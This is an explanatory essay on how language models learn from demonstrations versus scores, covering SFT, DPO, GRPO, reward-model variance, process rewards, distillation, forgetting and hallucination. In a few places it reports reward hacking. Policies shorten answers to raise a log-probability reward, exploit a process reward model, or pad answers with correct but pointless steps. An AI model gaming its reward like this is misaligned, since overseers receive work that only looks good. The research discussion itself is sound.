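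In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) recover rewards from a model trained only on demonstrations. They draw on inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain an expert's behavior. They prove that, under certain assumptions, SFT solves a problem of this kind, so the trained model's token probabilities contain an implicit reward for every token. Their reward for a token is its log-probability under the finished SFT model minus its log-probability under a copy saved halfway through training. This resembles DPO's implicit reward, with the halfway copy as the reference.

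In one of their examples, a worker earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for 5 hours of overtime. The researchers changed the overtime multiplier in a correct solution to 2.2. The recovered reward dropped at the wrong digit and changed little elsewhere.

They then used these rewards to train the SFT model further with a policy gradient, on the same prompts. Across four models and three benchmarks, GPT-4o preferred the new answers to those of the SFT model 55 to 67 percent of the time. Without the subtraction, the win rate fell below 50 percent in eleven of the twelve comparisons. A log-probability is never positive, so each additional token lowers the total, and the policy can raise its reward by writing less.

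These results show that demonstrations contain some information about which parts of an answer are good, but a demonstration is still not equivalent to a judgment of the alternatives. Suppose we recover rewards from a model that has taken one supervised step on "Canberra". The step lowered the logit of "I don't know" by 0.1 and the logit of "Sydney" by 0.6, so the recovered reward ranks "I don't know" above "Sydney". This ranking reflects only that the model used to say "Sydney" more often, not a preference for honesty, and it would reverse if the two starting probabilities were swapped. A real network could learn to prefer admissions of ignorance from demonstrations on other prompts, but only if someone had written demonstrations that admit ignorance.

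### Who wrote the text, and whether a bad answer can go down

The mathematics leaves two practical differences between the methods.

| Method | Who wrote the training text | What happens to a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | A person or another model | It loses only what the supplied answers gain |
| Rejection sampling | The model itself, before each round of fine-tuning | It loses only what the selected answers gain |
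| DPO | Often an earlier version of the model, sometimes other models | Training pushes it down if raters rejected it |
| Policy gradient | The model itself, during training | Training pushes it down if it scores below the baseline |

Who wrote the answers used in training affects which mistakes a model can correct. Unlike demonstrations, scores on the model's own answers apply to the errors it currently makes, and they stop having an effect once it stops making those errors.

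Whether the training answers come from a fixed dataset or from the model itself also affects how safely training can push an answer down. A probability can't exceed one, which limits how far training can raise it. But the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so a loss that rewards making an answer less probable can fall forever. If "Sydney" is in a fixed dataset as a bad example, each use of the example lowers the answer's logit in proportion to one minus its probability. The push is 0.4 when the model says "Sydney" 60 percent of the time and 0.999 when it says it 0.1 percent of the time. Training therefore keeps changing the weights at nearly full strength to suppress an answer the model almost never gives, and in a real network this can damage other answers that depend on the same weights. When the model writes its own samples, an answer that becomes rare also becomes rare in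 the training data, so the push fades.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes the failure of models trained on fixed negative examples as catastrophic. Removing the negative examples prevents this failure, but the policy then stays closer to the data and can make less progress before it needs new samples. DPO also trains on fixed pairs and relies on its shrinking steps to protect against the failure. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler version that raised the probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones without shrinking the steps, the model degenerated.

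## How much can a model learn from a single score?

A model trained on scores may get a single pass or fail for a whole answer, while a model trained on demonstrations gets a correction at every token. The score carries so much less information that it seems surprising that training on scores works at all.

### Counting bits

Information theory measures what an observer learns from an event by how improbable the event was. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and an event with one chance in a hundred carries 6.64 bits.

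Suppose a model passes a test with probability p. The average information in a pass-or-fail score is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average information in a pass/fail score reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model passes half the time. If the model passes 1 percent of the time, a pass carries 6.64 bits, but the other 99 percent of attempts fail, and each fail carries only 0.0145 bits. The average is then 0.08 bits per attempt.

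*bits per sample*, a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares the information in a score with the information in a demonstration. If the right answer is one token long, a demonstration carries −log₂ p bits, where p is the model's pass rate. For the model that says "Canberra" 30 percent of the time, the demonstration carries 1.74 bits and the score 0.88. At a pass rate of 1 percent, the figures are 6.64 and 0.08. The post adds that, under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. A model learning from scratch would therefore spend most of its training at pass rates where scores carry almost no information.

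The comparison isn't quite even, because the figure of 0.08 bits is for an observer who already expects the model to fail. If a question had only two possible answers, a fail would identify the right one, and the score would be as informative as the demonstration. But most prompts have far more than two. Policy gradient training is also slow at low pass rates, because its average step shrinks as the pass rate falls.

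The gap between what a model learns from a demonstration and from a score grows with the length of the answer. In the Oxford AIGI essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model late in pretraining gains about 3 bits from each token, because it can already predict most of the text. At that rate, a 500-token demonstration provides about 1,500 bits, while a pass-or-fail score on an answer of the same length provides at most 1 bit. Reasoning models write far more than 500 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 used 12,000 to 23,000 on a competition problem, and Ord guesses that long software tasks take a million. He concludes that reward training supplies between a thousand and a million times less information than pretraining for the same computation.

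Ord warns that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that partial credit would raise the limit for scores. Some bits are also more useful than others. Information about success at a task is always relevant to that task, while much of the information in pretraining text concerns details like the exact wording of a hasty online comment. He guesses that reward training can still produce great skill at the tasks it covers, but generalizes less to other tasks than pretraining does.

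### How few bits are enough

If scores supply little information, a small set of parameters should have room for all of it. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a much smaller set of added parameters. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers to each, or about 320,000 bits at one bit per answer. The smallest standard LoRA, with about 3 million parameters, reached the same accuracy as training all 8 billion. In supervised training, small LoRAs fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity. Both results fit the argument, though neither measures how many bits the model absorbed.

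In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so everything the model learned had to fit into 26 bytes, or 208 bits. They report that GRPO raised accuracy on grade-school word problems from 76 to 91 percent, while SFT with the same 13 parameters reached 83 percent. With 120 parameters, GRPO reached 95 percent and SFT reached 84.

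The size of the gain is uncertain, because the paper also lists the untrained model at 88.2 percent on these problems, a figure taken from earlier work. Against that baseline, training 13 parameters added less than 4 points. The gain is clearer on harder problems, where training 13 parameters raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1, compared with 55.2 from training all the weights.

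Very little mathematics fits in 208 bits, so the training must mostly have drawn out abilities the model already had. Qwen models also needed fewer parameters than Llama models, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining may have included similar problems.

They attribute the weakness of SFT to its demonstrations, which contain the author's phrasing and layout as well as the method of solution. The SFT loss doesn't distinguish what matters from what doesn't, so a model with very little room to store changes has to use some of it for phrasing. Reward training repeatedly pushes the features of an answer that go with success in the same direction, while its pushes on everything else tend to cancel out.

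The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues more generally that reward training supplies few bits, but all of them concern success at the task. As evidence, it notes that policy gradients beat repeated SFT on the model's own successful answers, although SFT computes a loss at every token. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the only new information about the task in those answers is that they passed. Counting bits therefore doesn't predict that SFT would win.

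The post accepts the count. It also accepts that reward training works only on a model that already succeeds fairly often, and couldn't teach a language from scratch. The remaining dispute is over how useful a bit is, and nobody has a general answer. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists it as an open problem to determine when pass-or-fail rewards are enough and when a model needs richer supervision.

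### When every answer gets the same score

Low pass rates are a particular problem for methods such as GRPO, in which the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. The table shows how often a group of eight answers contains both passes and fails.

| Pass rate | Average information per score (bits) | Groups of eight with both passes and fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.8% |
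| 1% | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57.0% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 99.2% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 7.7% |

At a pass rate of 1 percent, the model writes an average of 104 answers, or 13 groups of eight, for each group it can learn from. That group usually contains a single pass, which gets an advantage of +2.65, while each fail gets −0.38. The model therefore learns nothing from about a dozen prompts, then takes a large step toward one answer that may have passed by luck. Sampling 64 answers per prompt instead of eight raises the chance of at least one pass to 47 percent, but takes eight times the compute.

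Developers can instead start with easier tasks and raise the difficulty as the model improves. *bits per sample* suggests that this is why self-play works in games, where an opponent of nearly equal strength keeps the win rate close to 50 percent.

The answers in a group can also all get the same score because the model makes the same mistake every time. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 synthetic tasks in which a model diagnoses a failed training run and a program gives partial credit. Training on 1,200 demonstrations raised the base model's score on the harder tasks from 0.311 to 0.785, while fifteen steps of GRPO raised it only to 0.314. Sixty steps of GRPO after training on demonstrations added 0.0022, too little to distinguish from zero. The remaining errors were mostly identical from sample to sample,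 so there was little to compare within a group. The runs were short and the tasks came from 30 templates, which favors demonstrations, but identical errors would leave GRPO little to compare even without these limitations.

### An accurate reward model that trains slowly

Nearly equal scores also cause this problem. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly a policy gradient raises the true reward when a reward model supplies the scores. Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues also look at its reward variance, the average squared distance of its scores from their mean, taken over the policy's own answers. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. But a policy gradient multiplies each step by the difference between a score and the average,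 so if the policy's answers all get nearly the same score, the steps are tiny even when the reward model ranks every answer correctly.

Suppose the model from the Canberra example has a fourth possible answer, "Vienna", which it almost never gives. The correct order, from best to worst, is "Canberra", "I don't know", "Sydney", "Vienna". The table shows the scores from two reward models and the average change that each produces in the logits.

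| Answer | Probability | Accurate model's score | Change to logit | Rough model's score | Change to logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.3 | 1.00 | +0.0039 | 1.0 | +0.24 |
| "I don't know" | 0.1 | 0.99 | +0.0003 | −1.0 | −0.12 |
| "Sydney" | 0.6 | 0.98 | −0.0042 | 0.0 | −0.12 |
| "Vienna" | near 0 | −1.00 | near 0 | 0.5 | near 0 |

The accurate model ranks all six pairs correctly, and the rough model only three. But on this policy, the accurate model's reward variance is 0.00008, while the rough model's is 0.36. If the true rewards of the first three answers are +1, 0 and −1, training with the rough model initially raises the average true reward about 43 times as fast. Both models already use the range from −1 to 1, so stretching the accurate model's scores to a wider range wouldn't be a fair remedy. The accurate model uses nearly all of its range to separate "Vienna" from the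 other answers.

The same accurate reward model would quickly train a policy that said "Vienna" half the time and "Canberra" half the time, because the variance of its rewards would be 1. Razin and colleagues prove in general that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one, and that the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. They also prove a lower limit on training time that scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the limit tenfold.

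The proofs assume exact gradients, and some also assume that each answer has its own logit, as in the example. The researchers report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. In some cases, training on a reward model with higher variance did better than training on the true reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would restore the size of the steps in the example but would enlarge any noise in the scores by the same factor.

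A reward model can have high variance and still be bad. The rough model's mistakes do little harm here because it still scores "Canberra" highest. If it scored "Sydney" highest, it would make the policy worse just as quickly.

Even a verifier that never makes a mistake can have the same weakness as the accurate model. The variance of its pass-or-fail scores is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so it falls from 0.25 when half the answers pass to about 0.01 when 1 percent pass.

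### Which tokens earned the score?

When the scores do differ, the model still has to learn which parts of an answer made the difference. This is called the credit assignment problem. Pan and colleagues write the total reward as a sum over tokens, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H. With a score only at the end, every term is zero except the last, and they trace the problem to this lack of rewards for earlier tokens.

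A plain policy gradient deals with the problem by averaging. Suppose half of a model's answers include a check of the arithmetic. Answers with the check pass 60 percent of the time and answers without it 40 percent, so the average is 50. Half the answers also use "thus" where the others use "so", which doesn't affect whether they pass. In a single passing answer, "thus" gets the same push of +0.5 as the check. Over many answers, the pushes on "thus" average out to zero and those on the check to +0.1. It takes about 100 answers with the check for its average to be two standard errors above zero, and halving the effect quadruples that number. Long answers contain many choices with small effects, so assigning credit within them takes the most samples.

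### Outcome and process reward models

Developers can try to reduce this cost by training a network to score an answer partway through. An outcome reward model learns from answers labeled 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. As Lambert describes the usual design, it copies that label r onto every token and predicts a probability of correctness p_t at each one. The loss is the average over tokens of

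−[r log p_t + (1 − r) log(1 − p_t)]

A process reward model makes a prediction at the end of each reasoning step. Its loss has the same form, but each step has its own label.

Take the problem "Pens cost $3. Ben buys four and pays with a $20 note. How much change does he get?"

| Solution | Outcome labels | Process labels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 12, then 20 − 12 = 8 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 4 × 3 = 12, then 20 − 12 = 7 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
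| 4 × 3 = 13, then 20 − 13 = 8 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If a model gives the correct first step of the second solution a 0.8 probability of being correct, its loss on that step is 0.22 with the process label and 1.61 with the outcome label. The outcome label pushes the model to rate a sound step lower because of a later mistake. This evens out across many solutions, since most that begin with 4 × 3 = 12 end correctly. An outcome reward model therefore learns the chance that a solution beginning this way will end in the right answer. That estimate is useful, but learning it takes many examples. The model also learns to give high scores to errors that cancel out, because the final answer is still right.

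The best-known case for process labels is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. They collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps. Each reward model then picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each competition problem. The process model picked a correct solution 78.2 percent of the time, and the outcome model 72.4 percent. The researchers used the reward models only to select solutions, not to train the policy that wrote them.

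Using process rewards in training has proved harder. DeepSeek's report on R1 lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to judge for correctness, and that the policy learns to exploit the model that judges them. *bits per sample* cites this passage to explain why denser rewards for language models have been slow to develop. Lambert also points out that step labels record only whether a step is correct, not whether it leads toward the answer. If training adds up the rewards for all the steps, a policy can increase its total reward by writing correct but pointless ones.

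Developers can avoid human labels by having the model continue a solution several times from each step and counting how often the continuations end correctly. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, assessing one solution takes 80 extra completions. The same computation would produce 80 more ordinary answers, each with its own score.

Some researchers use process rewards for only part of training. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) starts with process rewards to shape the model's reasoning, then switches to a verifier that checks the final answer. On current evidence, process labels help select answers, but their advantage in training isn't clear enough to justify the extra work of producing them in general, especially where a verifier is available.

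### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation gets a score for each token without defining steps. The model being trained, called the student, writes an answer. A second model, the teacher, then reads it and computes the probability that it would have given to each token. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) gives the usual formula, which takes the place of the advantage in the policy gradient:

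A_t = log π_teacher(y_t) − log π_student(y_t)

Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the tokens before y_t. Suppose the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9, "I don't know" 0.08 and "Sydney" 0.02, while the student gives "Sydney" 0.6. If the student writes "Sydney", the token scores −3.4. "Canberra" would score +1.1. On average, training on these scores moves the student's distribution toward the teacher's.

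This version, which *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the most common, doesn't use the teacher's probability for "Canberra" when the student writes "Sydney". The feedback is still evaluative, but the student gets it for every token. Other versions compare the two models' probabilities for several likely tokens or for the whole vocabulary. Those give the student a full target at each position, as a demonstration would, but they require more computation.

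*Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a teacher's text as off-policy distillation. This kind of training gives the student a target at every token, but it doesn't cover the student's own mistakes.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares on-policy distillation with plain reward training. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which solved 55.0 percent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800 GPU hours, which Verma summarizes as roughly a tenth of the compute. The comparison leaves out the compute used to make the teacher, a larger model that had itself been through reward training. Distillation passed on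 what the teacher had learned from that training.

Scoring more tokens doesn't always help, which supports the view that some bits are more useful than others. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter teacher to train a 0.6-billion-parameter student. Accuracy was 30.2 percent when every token counted toward the loss and 38.4 percent when a random 80 percent did. With a 4-billion-parameter student, using a random 10 percent of the tokens gave almost the same accuracy as using all of them (70.6 versus 71.2 percent).

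The main limitation is the need for a teacher, which *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes must be at least as capable as the student in the standard uses. The developers of the most capable model don't have such a teacher. One way around this is to train a small model with rewards and measure how its token probabilities change. A larger student then gets a positive score for tokens that the training made more likely and a negative score for those it made less likely. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) improved this method by scoring only the 10% of positions in each answer where the small model had changed most. In seven of eight settings, this worked better than scoring every position, and in the other it tied.

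In self-distillation, the same model serves as student and teacher, but the teacher's prompt also includes a reference solution or the verifier's feedback. This extra information often lets the model recognize mistakes it would otherwise make. But a teacher with the solution in its prompt may favor tokens that the student has no basis for choosing, such as a jump straight to the right method. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) therefore uses the reward, rather than imitation of the teacher, to determine whether an answer becomes more or less likely. The gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities for each token only sets how much of the credit or blame that token gets.

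## When does judging produce a better model than copying?

A model that copies its demonstrations perfectly is only as good as the people or models that wrote them. Scoring doesn't have this limit, because people can often recognize an answer that is better than any they would have written. Experiments comparing the two methods mostly favor scoring, but they support different explanations for its advantage, and some of that advantage disappears when examined more closely.

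### Summaries that people preferred to the originals

Stiennon and colleagues ran the best-known early test in 2020, using Reddit posts that included a short summary by the poster. They trained some models by SFT to reproduce the posters' summaries, and others with PPO on the scores of a reward model that had learned from raters' comparisons of summaries. Raters then compared each model's summaries with the posters' own.

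The model trained on human feedback, which had 1.3 billion parameters, won 61 percent of these comparisons. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) gives this figure as the main result. An SFT model ten times as large won 43 percent. A model that imitated the authors perfectly would win 50 percent, so the larger model did slightly worse than the people it copied, while the smaller one did better.

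Reddit users wrote these summaries of their own posts, so beating them is easier than beating a careful editor. The models also wrote longer summaries, which raters tended to prefer. After adjusting for length, Stiennon and colleagues found that their larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65 percent of the time. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* also reports a test on news articles, which were not used in the comparisons or the reward training. At equal length, labelers rated this model's summaries higher than the human-written reference summaries.

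People also preferred summaries from a model trained on the reward model's scores to summaries from one trained on ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of judging. The reward model was trained on tens of thousands of human comparisons that the SFT models never received, so this extra data may explain some of the improvement.

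### One set of demonstrations, used in two ways

Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, used the same demonstrations for SFT and for RLSR, short for reinforcement learning with supervised reward. In RLSR, the model writes eight answers of its own and earns a higher reward the closer they come to the demonstration in meaning. An embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, processes both texts. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

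r = E(y) · E(y*) / (‖E(y)‖ ‖E(y*)‖)

Here y is the model's answer, y* is the demonstration and E is the embedding model. An answer worded differently from the demonstration can still get a reward near 1. Goldberg had suggested a similar scheme in 2023, with a trained text-comparison model as the judge. He also discussed the usual argument for it, that SFT penalizes any departure from the supplied wording, even when the model can already produce an equally good phrasing. He found this intuitive but not very convincing, because SFT works well in practice.

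Wang and colleagues trained three base models on 100,000 examples from each of two datasets, TULU and INFINITY. They used a small embedding model with 33 million parameters and a large one with 8 billion. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed competitor. The last column gives results for the large embedding model.

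| Base model and dataset | SFT | RLSR, small embedding model | RLSR, large embedding model | SFT, then RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, TULU | 4.1 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| Llama 8B, INFINITY | 14.9 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 30.5 |
| Qwen 7B, TULU | 8.3 | 16.4 | 14.2 | 17.5 |
| Qwen 7B, INFINITY | 21.0 | 26.3 | 30.4 | 31.9 |
| Qwen 32B, TULU | 14.1 | 19.1 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
| Qwen 32B, INFINITY | 37.1 | 35.9 | 42.2 | 46.5 |

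RLSR usually beat SFT, and using SFT first and RLSR second worked best in every row. But SFT was far better for Llama on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions such as a word limit. SFT on TULU raised Llama's score from 18.0 to 58.4, while RLSR gave 20.6 with the small embedding model and 13.7 with the large one. An answer can mean nearly the same as the demonstration and still break a word limit, so this reward probably did little to train the model to follow such instructions.

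On 18 other standard tests, including IFEval, RLSR with the small embedding model beat SFT on 9 to 16 of them, depending on the model and dataset. Some of these wins came from SFT making the model worse. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Llama scored 33.0 before training on TULU, 32.7 after RLSR and 23.1 after SFT. The researchers used different software for the two methods and a learning rate 10 to 30 times higher for SFT, so their settings may have caused part of the drop. RLSR also had information that wasn't in the demonstrations, because the embedding model had already learned from other text which sentences mean the same thing.

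### Why a detour through a reward model helps

Swamy and colleagues removed these differences. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, starting each run from the same SFT model and using the same preference pairs. In the offline version, they used DPO to train the policy directly on the pairs. In the online version, they trained a reward model on the pairs, generated 25 summaries of each post with the policy, and used the reward model to select the best and worst as a new pair for DPO. Both versions used the same optimizer and settings.

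GPT-4o chose the summaries from online training more often, although in theory the two versions should perform equally well under the assumptions described earlier, and the reward model adds no information to the preference pairs. The gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points when the researchers reduced the amount of preference data. A round of online training also improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the same pairs.

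The paper considers six explanations. One is that feedback on the policy's own answers is inherently more useful. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels on those answers come from a reward model trained on the old pairs, and that one could in principle calculate the best policy from the reward model without sampling any answers. Their objection is about information, and it leaves open whether fresh samples help a real optimizer, which has limited time.

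Extra samples might make the search easier even if they contain nothing new, just as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier when the solution is already fixed. The researchers tested this separately by adding prompts to nearly triple the number of training examples in the online version, but the win rate hardly changed.

Drift from the reference model probably doesn't fully explain why offline training does worse. Both versions used the same penalty for moving away from that model, and other researchers had found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the whole gap.

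To test whether reward models simply make better use of varied data, the researchers built a narrow dataset from the SFT model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. With this data, online training that started from the SFT model only matched DPO, but a round of online training after DPO still improved the model.

The fifth proposal is that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers. The experiments partly support it. An ordinary reward model predicted held-out choices better than a model that used a policy's log-probabilities as its score, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The three ranked in the same order when used to pick the best of many new summaries. These results don't explain why models with the same starting point and training data should differ, even on familiar kinds of text.

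Swamy and colleagues favor an explanation based on the generation–verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognizing one. In their example of a maze, a learner can be taught to judge routes from a few samples, because it only has to learn that good routes reach the exit without passing through a wall. Walking the maze is harder because the learner needs the right direction at every junction.

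Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complex ones. If the reward is simpler than the best policy, training a reward model finds a simple rule that fits the preferences, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that scores well under that rule. This limits the search to policies that are best under some simple reward. DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the training pairs but follow no simple rule. Both methods would find the same policy with unlimited data, so the proposed advantage of training a reward model first is that it needs fewer examples.

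If this explanation is right, online training should stop helping when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested this in two ways. First they asked for two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, and online training improved the win rate by about 1 percent at most. Then they measured quality by ROUGE-L, which depends on the words of one particular reference summary. A perfect judge would have to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could write it down. Online training gave no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO gave a small one. The researchers also found that reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at picking summaries as reward models of the same size as the policy, which fits the idea that summaries are easy to judge.

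Both results fit the prediction, but they could have other causes. Two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve. The reward model for ROUGE-L may have been inaccurate because its target was so hard to learn, and an inaccurate reward model wouldn't help under any of the explanations. The experiments also cover only summarization. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

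### Judging without being able to write

If judging is easier than writing, it seems natural that a policy used as a reward model should judge badly, because it has to learn to write good answers as well. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show that this doesn't follow. DPO's implicit reward depends on how much training has changed an answer's probability, not on how high the probability is. A policy can therefore score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while

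π(correct) ≤ π_ref(correct) × e^(δ/β)

If the reference model finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts and δ equals β, the trained policy could judge perfectly and still find a correct answer fewer than three times in a billion.

They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters as an ordinary reward model and as an implicit one. On new networks, the ordinary reward model distinguished correct from incorrect routes 98.0 percent of the time, and the implicit one did so 99.3 percent of the time. The policy behind the implicit reward model never produced a correct route.

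Razin and colleagues propose a different reason why implicit reward models often rank answers less accurately. An ordinary reward model scores the hidden state, which tends to be similar for sentences with similar meanings. An implicit reward is a sum over particular tokens, so raising the score of one answer can lower the score of a paraphrase. In one experiment, both types of model learned to prefer four expressions of agreement to four expressions of disagreement, and both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward models were still always right, while the implicit ones were right only about 2 percent of the time, far worse than guessing.

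The pattern was less extreme on real preference data. The table shows the average accuracy of reward models built from six language models and trained on UltraFeedback.

| Test answers | Ordinary reward model (%) | Implicit reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

The implicit models did better on mathematics and code, so neither type is always the better judge.

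These results undermine part of Swamy and colleagues' explanation, which attributed the poor accuracy of implicit reward models to the difficulty of learning to write. Razin and colleagues accept that the generation–verification gap may still explain why policies trained through a separate reward model write better answers than policies trained with DPO. But they point out that reliance on particular tokens could also explain it, and the summarization experiments don't show which explanation is right.

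### New rules and old skills

The earlier comparisons mostly use test prompts that resemble the training prompts. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu and colleagues (2025) changed the rules between training and testing. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, instructions such as "turn north" became "turn left". The percentages below are for the text versions under the changed rules.

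| Task | Before further training | After more SFT | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, success | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

More copying made the model worse at the changed task, while reward training made it somewhat better. But reward training needed some SFT first, because without it the model didn't produce answers in a usable form.

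*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that SFT models learned to ignore the rules in the prompt because the rules never varied during training. When the researchers varied the instructions and used demonstrations with written reasoning, SFT matched or beat reward training on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. SFT may therefore generalize well if the demonstrations require the model to use the instructions, but somebody has to anticipate which parts should vary.

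Reward training also tends to damage the model's existing skills less than copying does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models that had learned a new task equally well and found that those trained with rewards had forgotten less. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one, measured on prompts from the new task.

Judging can remove a model's wrong answers while changing the model less than copying would. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" with probability 0.3, "It is Canberra" with probability 0.1, and something wrong otherwise. A verifier accepts either wording. The smallest change that removes the wrong answers raises the two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, a KL divergence of 0.92 from the original model. If all the demonstrations use "It is Canberra", SFT pushes the model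 toward saying only that, a divergence of 2.30. The divergence is larger because SFT also teaches the longer wording, which is no more correct.

On this account, rewards help because they let the model keep using answers it already favors. In a toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct answers closest to the original policy, and SFT on those caused even less forgetting than reward training. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) reduced forgetting without a reward by training the model to imitate a copy of itself that had a demonstration in its prompt.

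Another objection comes from *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025), which found that a lower learning rate prevents much of the damage from SFT with little loss on the new task. *RL's Razor* tried many settings for each method, so the learning rate can't explain all of its results. The objection is stronger against comparisons like *RLSR*, which used a single, much higher learning rate for SFT.

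### Questions the model cannot answer

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that copying also encourages models to make things up. As Goldberg explains it, the argument concerns questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge. Suppose a demonstration names a small town's mayor. If the model already knows the name, SFT teaches it to use that knowledge. If it doesn't, SFT still trains it to give a name. It may memorize this one, but if it learns anything more general, it learns to produce a plausible name whenever someone asks for one.

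People who write demonstrations don't know what the model knows, so they can't avoid sometimes teaching it to invent answers, and they can't tell where to write "I don't know". With reward training, invented answers usually turn out wrong and get low scores, so the model can learn to rely on its own knowledge or abstain. Goldberg concluded that open models trained to imitate ChatGPT would learn to answer questions beyond their own knowledge, and perhaps to decline questions they could have answered.

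A reader of his post objected that InstructGPT's results suggest the opposite. In those results, the SFT model made up information less often than either GPT-3 or the models trained with rewards. Ouyang and colleagues reported rates of 41 percent for GPT-3 and 21 percent for InstructGPT. Another reader replied that SFT had this advantage only at the largest model size, and that the reward-trained models were better at following instructions.

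The InstructGPT figures come from tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, where an answer counts as invented if it contains information that isn't in the text. Schulman's argument is about questions with no supplied text, so the figures don't test it. They do contradict the broader claim that reward training reduces all invention.

Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested Schulman's concern about demonstrations more directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first estimated which facts a model already knew, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm. These results support Schulman's concern, although the experiment didn't include a model trained with rewards.

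Whether rewards do better depends on how they treat "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider scoring that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is positive only when p is above 0.75. Take 100 questions on which the model is 60 percent sure. Answering all of them would earn 60 points and lose 120, so it should abstain. At 80 percent, it would earn 80 and lose 60, so it should answer. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile above a confidence of t.

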